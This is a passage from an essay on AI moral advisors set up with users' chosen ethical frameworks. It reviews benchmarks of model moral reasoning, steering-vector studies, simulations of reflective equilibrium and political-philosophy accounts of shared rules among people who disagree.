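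Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underrates models generally. They found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those criteria raised scores by 18.4 points on average. They also had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. Three leading models covered 84–89% of the points the philosophers had listed, although their own answers to the same dilemmas had scored only 68–72%. So the models can identify more moral considerations than they include in their answers, but the omitted ones don't help Tom, who sees only the answer.

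Their corrections apply to the general dilemmas, so they don't explain why some theories score lower than others. *MoReBench* suggests that Kantian and utilitarian writing is more common in the academic literature, or that training on human ratings favours it. The scenarios could also explain the difference, because each theory had its own set and one set may have been harder. Separate evidence points to a problem with contractarianism. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked which theory dominated at each of four steps in about 2,400 chains of reasoning by two models. In the sample it used to study the models' internal workings, neither model had any stable contractarian runs.

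None of the five theories is a religious tradition, so these scores are weak evidence about Maya's advisor. Catholic social teaching at least has a vast written record. A model would probably do worse with a tradition that people pass on mainly by word of mouth.

### Where people disagree

Most people who ask for moral advice don't name a theory. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments with those of users on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 1,618 dilemmas with about 52,000 human judgments, and rewrote the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They asked each model for as many judgments as there were human ones. If 60% of the human judgments and 85% of the model's were that the behaviour was acceptable, the gap for that dilemma was 25 points.

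That is also the average gap for the best single models, which were OpenAI's. Models did well on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive ones, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, often because a model kept giving the same verdict on a question that divided the forum about evenly.

The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 types. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions for models and 35.2% for people. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models were mostly repeating values that people also commonly cite. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

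To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues built value profiles for the models by counting how often people mentioned each value in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or work. For each judgment, they drew a small set of weighted values at random from those frequencies and told the model to judge by them. The average gap was 8 points with this method, compared with 22 for the best alternative, a panel of ten different models. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The diversity of values in the explanations rose by 13.1%, which brought it about halfway to the human level. The method also worked on 300 dilemmas not used to build the profiles, though less well, with the gap falling from 24 points to 11.

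The profiles contained no verdicts, so a model could have kept its original opinion and justified it with the values on its list. But the verdicts changed a great deal, so the profiles must have affected more than the wording. That is encouraging for Tom and Maya, but the result only describes the answers in aggregate. Hundreds of answers with different profiles can add up to the right percentages even if many of them are poorly supported by their profiles. Kierans and colleagues distinguish predicting how a population's judgments will divide on a question from giving a judgment with a justification that validly derives it from a theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model can do either without the other, and an advisor with a chosen framework needs to do the second.

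### Different labels on similar models

Maya's and Tom's advisors may well run on the same model, since a company that sells both has little reason to train two. Even if they use different companies, the models may resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and some matched word for word. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

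Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these figures overstate the case. Any two answers to one request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original study's main threshold for convergence. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Still, pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so part of the effect remained. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

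Neither study looked at moral advice from models with an assigned framework, and the success of prompting suggests that an instruction to reason as a utilitarian would make their answers somewhat less alike. The shared habits probably matter most where the framework gives no guidance, such as which charities come to mind or how firmly the advisor commits to an answer. In *MoReBench*, for example, two Claude models often ended their reasoning with a "nuanced compromise" where other models proposed concrete steps. If both siblings' advisors had that habit, both might suggest splitting the £10,000 because of the habit rather than because of Catholic teaching or utilitarianism.

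Evidence from moral questions also suggests that models share errors. Russo and colleagues' panel drew on ten models from six families, yet its gap of 22 points was only three points better than that of the best single models. If the models' errors had been independent, combining the models should have helped more. Models may also share a default of relying heavily on autonomy. Maya's advisor could quote the popes accurately and still give autonomy more weight than the popes do.

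But models from different companies differ. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench put leading models through 100 everyday scenarios, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Anthropic's recent Claude models were the most duty-based. One of them, Opus 4.7, complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. An online summary of the results, *Ethical Stances Vary Sharply Across Models*, describes xAI's Grok 4.2 as the most focused on outcomes and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as notably easy to steer. These defaults create the opposite risk for the siblings. If Maya used Claude and Tom used Grok, some of their disagreement might come from the companies' defaults rather than the frameworks they chose.

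### Telling reasoning from vocabulary

So neither agreement nor disagreement between two advisors shows that they reason differently. Checking how often each one uses its framework's terms doesn't help much either. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a way to steer models by changing their internal activity. Its measure of the effect is how likely the model is to choose "deontological" or "utilitarian" when completing a sentence that begins "From a … perspective". But the argument that follows could be the same whichever label the model picks.

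A better test scores every answer against both theories. Xu and Sun (2026) did this with three small open models in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They gave each answer one score from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and another for utilitarian reasoning. Answers earned credit for applying a theory's standard to the facts of the case, but not for naming the theory or reaching its usual verdict. This matters because the two theories often support the same action. In Xu and Sun's example, a Kantian and a utilitarian can both reject lying to a friend, the Kantian because it uses the friend as a tool and the utilitarian because they expect it to do more harm than good.

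When Xu and Sun asked for one theory in the prompt, its score rose and the other's fell, shifting the difference between them by 0.75 to 1 point. A plain instruction therefore changed the reasons as well as the words. They then tried "steering vectors", which are numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. They built the Kantian vector by recording how that activity changed when the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning instead of a plain decision, and they built the utilitarian vector the same way. The two vectors were interchangeable. Each moved both scores by about the same amount, and at the stronger setting between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. Each vector was mostly a general push to apply some ethical theory.

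Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did push answers apart, so the failure isn't a limit of steering vectors in general. But if a company used vectors like the moral ones to set up a Catholic advisor and a utilitarian advisor, the two could give the same advice. Comparing each advisor's answers before and after steering wouldn't reveal the problem, because the utilitarian vector can make answers both more utilitarian and more Kantian. Larger models may behave differently, and the study covered only two theories.

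Marking answers in this way still relies on what the advisor writes, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. None of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether they were. Verdicts alone don't show how the advisor reached them either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one field, the models were similarly accurate but differed widely in how closely their process matched the organisation's.

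Changing the facts is a better test of whether an advisor keeps to its given values. Suppose Tom's advisor recommends the clinics because of their cost, and Maya's because they are locally controlled. A sharp rise in drug prices should then weaken the recommendation from Tom's advisor much more than the one from Maya's. If a foreign contractor takes over the clinics and treats just as many children at the same price, Maya's advisor should be the one whose recommendation weakens more. If both advisors change their recommendations in both cases, or neither does in either case, their recommendations don't depend on the reasons they give.

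A model that keeps to its values should give the same moral judgment when only irrelevant details change. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model applies one ethical stance consistently when the wording changes but the underlying conflict stays the same. Snoswell and colleagues call earlier results on consistency discouraging, and Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Tom and Maya can try a rough version of this test by putting each altered case to their advisors in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. They should also repeat the original question a few times, because they can't learn much about drug prices from an advisor whose answers to the same question vary.

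## Whether reflection leads different people to the same moral view

Suppose Maya's and Tom's advisors pass all these tests. Each has its user's values right, reasons from them, and helps its user reach a reflective equilibrium between judgments and principles. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether such reflection would bring people closer to agreement if, like the siblings, they started from different judgments and principles. Since 2021, some of them have tested their answers on computer models of reflection.

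### The no-convergence objection

In a 1974 review of Rawls's book, Peter Singer objected that reflective equilibrium is too subjective. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) quotes Brandt's later remark that the method seems to be little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". If each person only has to make their own views fit together, people who start with different moral views may well end up with different ones.

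Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in 2010. They granted, for the sake of argument, that one person starting from one set of judgments would always reach the same equilibrium, but they denied that people with different starting judgments would reach the same one. This matters if a good method of inquiry should lead rational people who follow it perfectly to agree. If two astronomers used the same method without a mistake and still disagreed about the distance to a star, we would suspect the method.

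Such disagreement matters more for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody believes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, read the philosopher Michael Smith as holding that realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. On that view, permanent disagreement between a perfectly rational Maya and a perfectly rational Tom would mean that there was no moral fact for either of them to discover. Other realists can reply that a fact may exist even if a method fails to find it, in which case the disagreement counts against reflective equilibrium but not against realism.

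Some critics argue that the process of reflection can itself produce disagreement, whatever people believed at the start. Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that reflection involves choices that the method doesn't settle. Flora, the diner with the grandmother, could have refused the chicken or narrowed her principle, and either would have made her views consistent again. Two people who began with exactly her views could therefore disagree after the first dinner.

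Defenders have several replies. Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer accept that more than one view can be justified. Michael DePaul expects wide reflection to leave a small number of significantly different moral views. Folke Tersman, who considers this the most troubling objection to the method, argues that you shouldn't build on a judgment if someone who is as good a judge as you are disagrees with it, because you can't then treat it as a considered judgment. On his view, Maya and Tom would set aside their opinions about the hostel and the nets and begin with what they share, perhaps that the money should go to people in need.

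Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to fit, more theories will fit them, so the siblings' views could diverge again. They also have to see each other as equally good judges, and Tom may doubt that about someone who defers to popes. Tersman answers that people who disagree about a lot still share enough moral principles to recognise a peer. That is plausible for a brother and sister, but less so for strangers with very different frameworks.

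### A formal model of reflection

Much of this debate made no progress because nobody had precisely defined the method of reflective equilibrium. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a version that a computer can run. It has a fixed pool of sentences about one topic, together with their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but they may have no view on some sentences, and their commitments may contradict each other in ways they haven't noticed. Their *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and it implies whatever follows from them through the listed arguments.

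A single score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

*A* stands for account, which is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication that the person hasn't accepted. To get *A*, you add up these penalties, divide by the number of sentences in the pool (leaving out the negations), square the result and subtract it from 1.

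*F* stands for faithfulness to the starting commitments. The calculation is the same, with a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment the person has dropped or reversed and no penalty for new commitments.

*S* stands for systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1) / *n*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *n* is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.

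The three α's are weights that add up to 1, and they determine what happens when the aims conflict.

Reflection then alternates between two steps. The person first keeps their commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest *Z*, then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest *Z*. If several options tie for the highest *Z* and none is the current one, the program picks one of them at random. The steps repeat until neither changes anything, which must happen eventually because every change raises *Z* and the number of combinations is finite. The result is a *full equilibrium* if no other combination has a higher *Z* and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

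### The trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one workman instead of five.
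3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

In Freivogel's example, a person accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no opinion about sentence 4, which implies sentences 1 and 3 but contradicts sentence 2. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10, and reports where the person ends up. The formulas also give the scores at the intermediate steps.

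The person first needs a theory. One candidate is sentence 4 by itself. It contradicts one commitment (a penalty of 1) and implies one sentence the person hasn't accepted (a penalty of 0.3). Dividing the total of 1.3 by 4 and squaring the result gives about 0.106, so *A* is 0.894. The alternative is to treat sentences 1, 2 and 3 as separate principles. They match the commitments almost perfectly, but because these three principles imply only four sentences (those three and the denial of sentence 4), the theory's systematicity is 0.75.

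| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | Unchanged | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Sentence 4 | Unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Sentence 4 | Accept 4, keep 2 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Sentence 4 | Accept 4, drop 2 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Sentence 4 | Accept 4, deny 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

Sentence 4 scores higher in the first step, at 0.942 against 0.909. In the second step the person revises their commitments to fit it, and the revision that scores best is to accept sentence 4 and deny sentence 2. They now believe that the bystander must not touch the switch. No further change improves the score, so this is a full equilibrium. Thomson came to the same conclusion about the bystander in 2008, after years of thinking the opposite.

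The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a second person has the same three judgments and knows the same arguments, but gives faithfulness a weight of 0.40 and systematicity only 0.05. For them, the theory with three principles scores 0.984 in the first step and sentence 4 still scores 0.942. They keep all their judgments, add the denial of sentence 4, and finish in a full equilibrium with a score of 0.988. So two people who started with the same judgments disagree about the bystander and the general principle after flawless reflection.

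Beisbart and colleagues leave open what should determine the weights. The method might require particular weights, the right weights might vary with the topic, or each person might be free to choose. If people are free to choose, reflective equilibrium covers more of the ways they actually change their minds, but it gives them less guidance.

Oddly, the measure of systematicity also gives full marks to any theory with one principle, however little it implies. With Freivogel's weights, someone who gave up every judgment about trolleys and believed only sentence 1 would score 0.975, while someone who kept all three judgments would score at most 0.966. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, acknowledge shortcomings in the measure and examine alternatives. They tested four variants of the model under a wide range of conditions and found that its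 behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. So the exact percentages from any one set of simulations matter less than the direction of change.

### What happened to Freivogel's pairs

To find out how often reflection brings people together, Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of random arguments, each connecting seven sentences. For each set he drew two random starting positions, to represent two people starting to think about the same topic. The two had the same arguments and weights, and differed only in their starting commitments. The sentences had no content, so nothing specific to morality could affect the outcome.

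About half of the 26,000 starting positions (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Freivogel focused on these, because critics can't fairly blame a method for results that don't meet its own standard. Of these positions, 77% led to exactly one full equilibrium. The rest led to two or more, because the program had to break ties at random. Bonevac and McPherson are therefore right that one starting position can lead to several equilibria, although in this model it usually doesn't.

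In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27%. In the other 73%, they ended with different views even though they had the same arguments and standards and reflected perfectly.

Two people's views can differ and still be compatible, which in the model means that their combined commitments contain no contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% became compatible.

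Part of this seemingly large gain comes from people resolving contradictions in their own views. Anyone whose starting commitments contradict each other counts as incompatible with everybody, and a full equilibrium removes such contradictions. A separate measure compares views sentence by sentence, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity on this measure rose from 0.46 to 0.57, so people did move closer together, but only modestly.

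Compatible pairs still differ wherever one person has a view and the other has none. If Maya thinks charities should never pay their directors large salaries and Tom has never considered the question, they don't yet disagree, but they may once his advisor raises it.

Reflection made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In these cases, the only theories that could cover both people's starting commitments were very unsystematic. Each person chose a more systematic theory, the two theories contradicted each other, and each person then revised their commitments to fit their own theory.

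Freivogel also tested the most extreme version of the objection, that reflection can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting positions. In the median case, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but these reached only 22 different end positions. Reflection therefore eliminated most combinations of views, but it didn't eliminate any single claim, because in all 30 sets every sentence appeared in some end position and its negation appeared in another. If this holds for people, a user with an unusual moral opinion can probably find some equilibrium that contains it, but will have to accept the other commitments in that equilibrium.

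Freivogel thinks these results favor the method, because reflection promotes agreement without forcing everyone into one view. That seems to answer Brandt, since merely reshuffling prejudices would not reduce 870 positions to 22. It is a weaker reply to Kelly and McGrath, who wanted a method that leads rational people to the same view. The simulations also gave each pair a common stock of arguments, which Maya and Tom don't have. Their advisors look up different facts and may disagree about what follows from them.

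### Reflecting on one case at a time

In Beisbart and colleagues' model, people review all their moral beliefs at once, which nobody actually does. People deal with moral problems one at a time, as they come up. Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled that kind of reflection and found much less agreement.

In their model, a case is a row of five yes-or-no answers. Suppose the questions are whether a charity helps people in severe need, is run by local people, is in the giver's home town, relies on volunteers, and helps families. A charity with all five features is YYYYY. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features that can differ from the central case in an acceptable case. With YYYYY at the centre and a tolerance of 0.2, a person accepts any charity that differs on at most one feature. Some cases also have an intuition, which is a label for whether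 the person feels they should accept or reject the case.

Maya and a friend from her parish might both begin with that rule. They then hear about a locally run clinic abroad whose paid staff treat families in severe need (YYNNY). Both feel that it deserves support, but the rule excludes it because it differs from their central case on two features. They could ignore the feeling, put off the case, raise the tolerance, or move the central case. Both choose to move the central case just far enough to include the clinic. Maya's becomes a charity abroad with volunteers (YYNYY), and her friend's becomes a charity at home with paid staff (YYYNY).

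Next, they consider a locally run group of volunteers abroad who help single adults in severe need (YYNYN). Neither woman has an intuition about this group, so each applies her rule. Maya accepts the group because it differs from her central case on one feature. Her friend rejects it because it differs from her own central case on three. They reached different answers even though they began with the same rule, looked at the same cases in the same order, had the same intuitions and made no mistakes.

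Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran this process with ten agents at a time. An agent reached equilibrium when it had sorted all 32 possible cases in line with its rule. Apart from trivial rules that accept everything or nothing, there are 128 possible rules, so two agents picking at random would choose the same one less than 1% of the time. When the agents started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Even the best results from different starting rules showed less agreement than the worst results from a shared rule.

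Sharing a starting rule helped agents converge, but they came close to a single equilibrium only when they also had the same way of handling conflicts, ranking of which features matter most, proportion of cases with intuitions, and order of cases. Agents that mostly adjusted their tolerance diverged less than agents that mostly moved their central case, because a tolerance can only go up or down, while a central case can change in five places. Agents that picked a strategy at random diverged most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also found that agents reached almost the same rule less often than they reached clearly different ones.

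In this model, agents with more intuitions agreed less, even though their rules had more evidence to fit. Each intuition can conflict with an agent's rule, and two agents can resolve the same conflict differently. An agent is also not allowed to change its rule in a way that would overturn an earlier verdict, so a chance choice in the third case limits what it can do in the twentieth.

The intuitions in most of these simulations were random, so no simple rule could have fitted them all. Real moral intuitions are surely more orderly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tried to allow for this by tying the intuitions to a key feature, so that agents never felt they should accept a case that lacked this feature. This reduced the number of equilibria when at most about a tenth of the cases had intuitions, but made no noticeable difference when more of them did.

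### Why the two models give different answers

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Freivogel started with random pairs who disagreed about a great deal, so their agreement could increase substantially. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's main results began with ten agents who had the same rule, so any change could only reduce agreement. They also counted identical equilibria, while Freivogel's most encouraging figures concern views that are compatible or similar. Both studies found that people usually don't reach exactly the same view.

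The remaining difference comes mainly from what people can reconsider. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person sees every sentence and every argument from the start and can revise any commitment at any time. They also prefer systematic theories, and since there are few of these, people with many different starting views end up with one of the same few. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, agents see one case at a time, never reconsider a verdict, and have no preference for some rules over others.

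Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour agreement, so real people should agree less. This is doubtful for the ban on reopening verdicts, which guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium but also preserves the effects of every early accident. They acknowledge a trade-off of this kind. People who could revise their earlier verdicts might take longer to settle but agree more once they had.

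A conversation with an advisor is more like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, since users bring up problems as they arise, in no planned order. But an advisor with a long memory could set out a year's worth of a user's judgments side by side and ask which ones belong together, something few people manage alone. That would move the user's reflection closer to the kind that Freivogel simulated, and it might make the order of their problems matter less.

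### People who compare notes

In neither model do the agents talk to each other. Freivogel's pairs never learn that they have reached different conclusions, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's ten agents share only what the programmers gave them. Real people find out that others disagree, and many philosophers think this should make them look again. Freivogel suggests that people in different equilibria have reason to ask whether they are really in equilibrium at all. He leaves open whether a model with such exchanges would produce more consensus or more polarisation. (Richard Lohse has used a variant of the model to study when people with different doctrines come to share political principles, but they too reflect separately.)

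Baumgaertner and Lassiter have since added a limited form of conversation, modelled on how courts treat earlier rulings. Whenever an agent classifies a case, it announces the result to its neighbours. A neighbour whose rule and intuition conflict can use the announcement to break the tie. According to Brun and colleagues, groups with more connections between members were more likely to settle on the same principle.

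This is encouraging, though it doesn't quite fit the siblings. The agents in that model helped each other find one correct rule that all their intuitions pointed to, but Maya's and Tom's intuitions may not point to any common rule. Agreement through precedent can also depend on who happened to speak first, and a group could settle on a poor principle that way as easily as on a good one. In models of how opinions spread, people influence one another much more strongly, but these models usually leave out how people fit principles to judgments.

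### How firmly an advisor should protect starting views

These philosophers' results bear on how much an advisor should protect a user's starting judgments, though none of them was designing an advisor. Suppose Tom feels it would be wrong to miss Maya's wedding to earn more money for mosquito nets, although his utilitarian principles seem to require it. One advisor might help him find a version of utilitarianism that lets him go. Another might ask whether his feeling is only habit. The first protects his starting judgment more than the second does, much as a higher weight on faithfulness would. An advisor that "drops anchor", in Lang's phrase, goes further and resists Tom even when he wants to change.

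Freivogel repeated his simulations with other weights. The table shows how often pairs reached the same view, how many pairs were compatible before and after reflection, and the median number of different end positions when he tried every starting point.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Same view | Compatible pairs | End positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
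| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

When faithfulness had the most weight, people agreed least and ended in the largest number of different positions. But systematicity also had its lowest weight in that row, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. The third and fourth rows are more informative because systematicity has the same weight in both. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.25, while lowering the weight on account, reduced the share of pairs with the same view from 31% to 24%. It barely changed how many pairs were compatible after reflection or the number of end positions. These figures come from partly different sets of pairs, so small differences between them mean little.

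It seems reasonable to infer that users will tend to keep disagreeing if their advisors are set to protect their starting views strongly. How much the advisors favour simple, general principles probably affects agreement at least as much. These inferences rest on an analogy, since no chatbot calculates *Z*, and nobody has yet tested them on people who use real advisors.

Even if the inference is right, designers shouldn't simply reduce the protection. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for staying faithful to starting judgments. These judgments may have some credibility of their own, and someone who abandons too many of them may no longer be thinking about the question they began with. If Tom's advisor talks him out of every feeling that doesn't fit his theory, he may lose the ones that were right.

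Philosophers disagree about how strongly to protect a person's first judgments from revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a range of positions. Narrow equilibrium allows only minor changes to these judgments. Elgin presumes in their favour but lets good reasons override them. DePaul gives them no priority, so a person may undergo something like a conversion, for example after reading Marx or Nietzsche. A company that picks a default for its advisor takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not.

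Favouring systematic principles isn't neutral either. Tom's strict utilitarianism has one principle that covers everything, so it rates as highly systematic before anyone has considered a single case. If pluralists like Berlin are right, an accurate moral theory will be untidy, and an advisor that rewards tidiness will lead its users away from it. Those users might well agree with each other more as a result, but that wouldn't show they were right, because Freivogel's simulated people also came to agree more, and their sentences had no content to be right about.

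## Shared rules without shared values

Most of Freivogel's simulated pairs still held different views after flawless reflection. Maya and Tom may also keep disagreeing, but they still have their aunt's money to give away and a father to look after. Political philosophers have long studied the same problem on a larger scale, because citizens with incompatible religions and moralities have to live under one set of laws. Four of their answers are useful here, and they differ mainly in what reason each person needs for following a shared rule.

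The siblings' possible terms for the £10,000 (equal control, open reasoning and honest figures) make a good test.

### Four accounts of why people keep to shared rules

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on holding incompatible moral doctrines, so a just society can't rest on any one of them. He proposed basing it on a "political conception", a set of principles about basic rights and institutions that fits into many doctrines without depending on any particular one. In an overlapping consensus, people support these principles for reasons drawn from their own doctrines. Maya might keep to the terms out of respect for her brother, and Tom because trust within families makes lives go better. Rawls's best argument is that such agreements last. If a lawyer tells Tom that he can release the money without Maya's signature, he still has his reason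 to keep to the terms. But people disagree about justice almost as much as they disagree about religion. Rawls counts only "reasonable" doctrines, which already accept fair cooperation between equals, so his consensus leaves out the people with whom agreement is hardest.

John Gray thinks that even this is too demanding. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he extends Berlin's pluralism to justice, because he thinks the demands of justice can conflict with each other as other values do. People with very different ways of life can still share an interest in peace, and they can accept institutions that serve it for whatever reasons they have. This arrangement, a modus vivendi, suits users whose frameworks have almost nothing in common, because nobody's advisor has to find a moral argument for the rules. Rawls objected that such terms depend on the balance of power. If Tom accepted them only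 because he needed Maya's signature, he would have no reason to keep to them after the lawyer's news. The terms can also be unfair to whoever had less to bargain with. Gray adds some minimum standards, which rule out evils such as genocide and torture, so he doesn't rely on bargaining alone either.

The agreement on the church-run clinics is an example of what Sunstein, writing about judges, called an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges have to decide a case without first settling whether Kant or Bentham was right, so they agree on the outcome and leave the deeper theory out of the judgment. This saves time and spares the losing side from being told that their most basic beliefs are false. But an agreement without a theory gives little guidance on the next case, and it can hide an injustice that nobody has had to defend.

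AI advisors also make such agreements harder, because they supply moral theory on demand. Siblings who would happily have funded the clinics can each ask why, receive a fluent page of Catholic or utilitarian argument, and discover a disagreement that didn't need to come up. Their rule about showing each other the reasoning makes this more likely, but it also helps them predict when the agreement will break down. If they want to understand their agreement, they have to accept that agreeing will be harder.

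The fourth account comes from Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), and Kevin Vallier. Rawls had wanted citizens to justify basic laws to each other with reasons that all of them could share, which he called "public reason". That asks a Catholic to leave some of her strongest reasons out of the discussion. Gaus and Vallier drop this requirement. For them it is enough that each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept the rule, even if no two people have the same reason. (Philosophers call this a "convergence" view, which is confusing, because people converge only on the rule and nobody's moral view has to move.)

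Advisors with chosen frameworks could serve this account well, since each can look for reasons its own user accepts. However, the account seems to give everyone a veto. Gaus replies that people should compare a proposed rule with having no rule. Maya and Tom may favour different rules about who decides on their father's treatment, but both might prefer any of several rules to a fight at his bedside. They would then have several acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose one. Gaus expects custom to settle such choices over time, but that does little to help a family that must decide within a week. A person who would do well without a rule can also still block many proposed rules.

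### Lohse's test of overlapping consensus

Rawls acknowledged that he had not shown that an overlapping consensus would form. He also assumed that every doctrine in it must *support* the political conception, not merely tolerate it. That is a high standard, because many moral doctrines barely address constitutions. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse, 2024) treats the assumption as a hypothesis. Perhaps someone whose doctrine doesn't address politics could endorse the conception on its own merits, or accept a mild conflict between the two.

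He tested it with a variant of Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflection. His simulated people change one sentence at a time, because there are too many combinations for a computer, or a person, to compare. Just 20 sentences and their negations allow about 3.5 billion possible sets of commitments.

Each simulated society had 17 sentences: four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. Each doctrine randomly implied, contradicted or had no bearing on each everyday judgment. People started with random everyday judgments and no opinion about doctrines or politics. Lohse then connected the four doctrines to the conception in 70 combinations of five connection types, and ran 1,000 reflections for each combination. On average, 34.7% of the reflections ended with the person accepting the conception.

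| Connection between a doctrine and the conception | Acceptance when no doctrine has it | Acceptance when all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine implies the conception (support) | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| No connection (neutrality) | 39.4% | 0% |
| The doctrine contradicts the conception | about 40% | 0% |
| The conception implies the doctrine | 49.8% | 0% |
| Rejecting the doctrine implies the conception | 10.8% | 100% |

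Lohse could not think of a real doctrine and conception connected in either of the ways in the last two rows. Of the other three connections, only support made people more likely to accept the conception, as Rawls had assumed. The figures in the middle column need careful reading because each averages over every mixture of the other connections. The 33.5% who accepted the conception without any supporting doctrine must have done so almost entirely through the odd connection in the last row.

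In a more realistic, mixed society with two supporting doctrines and two neutral ones, 32.7% of reflections ended in acceptance of the conception, compared with 37.6% when the two neutral doctrines were replaced by ones that contradicted it. So in this model, acceptance was no higher with doctrines that tolerated the shared rules than with doctrines that rejected them. Even with four supporting doctrines, about a quarter of people did not accept the conception, probably because many people never settle on a doctrine. Across all the simulations, 37% of reflections ended with a theory made up only of everyday judgments, and nothing connects those judgments to politics.

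The poor result for neutrality follows almost directly from the model's design. Nobody in the model starts with a political judgment, such as that innocent people shouldn't go to prison, so the conception has no judgments of its own to explain, and a person with a neutral doctrine has no route to accepting it. Lohse acknowledges this and calls the study a benchmark for more realistic ones. He suggests adding political judgments, which people who grew up under the same institutions might share. Rawls thought that many citizens first come to value their constitution for the good it does and later adjust their doctrines to fit. The model also includes only one conception, and it measures how often individuals accept that conception, not how often a whole society does. Lohse adds that some connections might produce agreement by reducing the variety of doctrines, which would defeat the purpose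 of finding rules that people with different doctrines can share.

With those reservations, the study gives some reason to think that an advisor should help its user connect shared rules to their own framework. Maya's advisor could point out that Catholicism forbids bearing false witness, which gives her a religious reason not to misstate the figures. The reason has to be genuine, because if the advisor makes up a Catholic argument for a company's policy, Maya will stop accepting the policy once a priest tells her the argument isn't Catholic.

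### Moral filters and a universal threshold

An advisor that works from any values it receives will serve a psychopath as well as anyone else. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters" that restrict which values any user can give it. A pool of moral experts would choose the filters, and people could pursue their own moral goals within these limits. One filter might stop the advisor from giving advice about killing or stealing.

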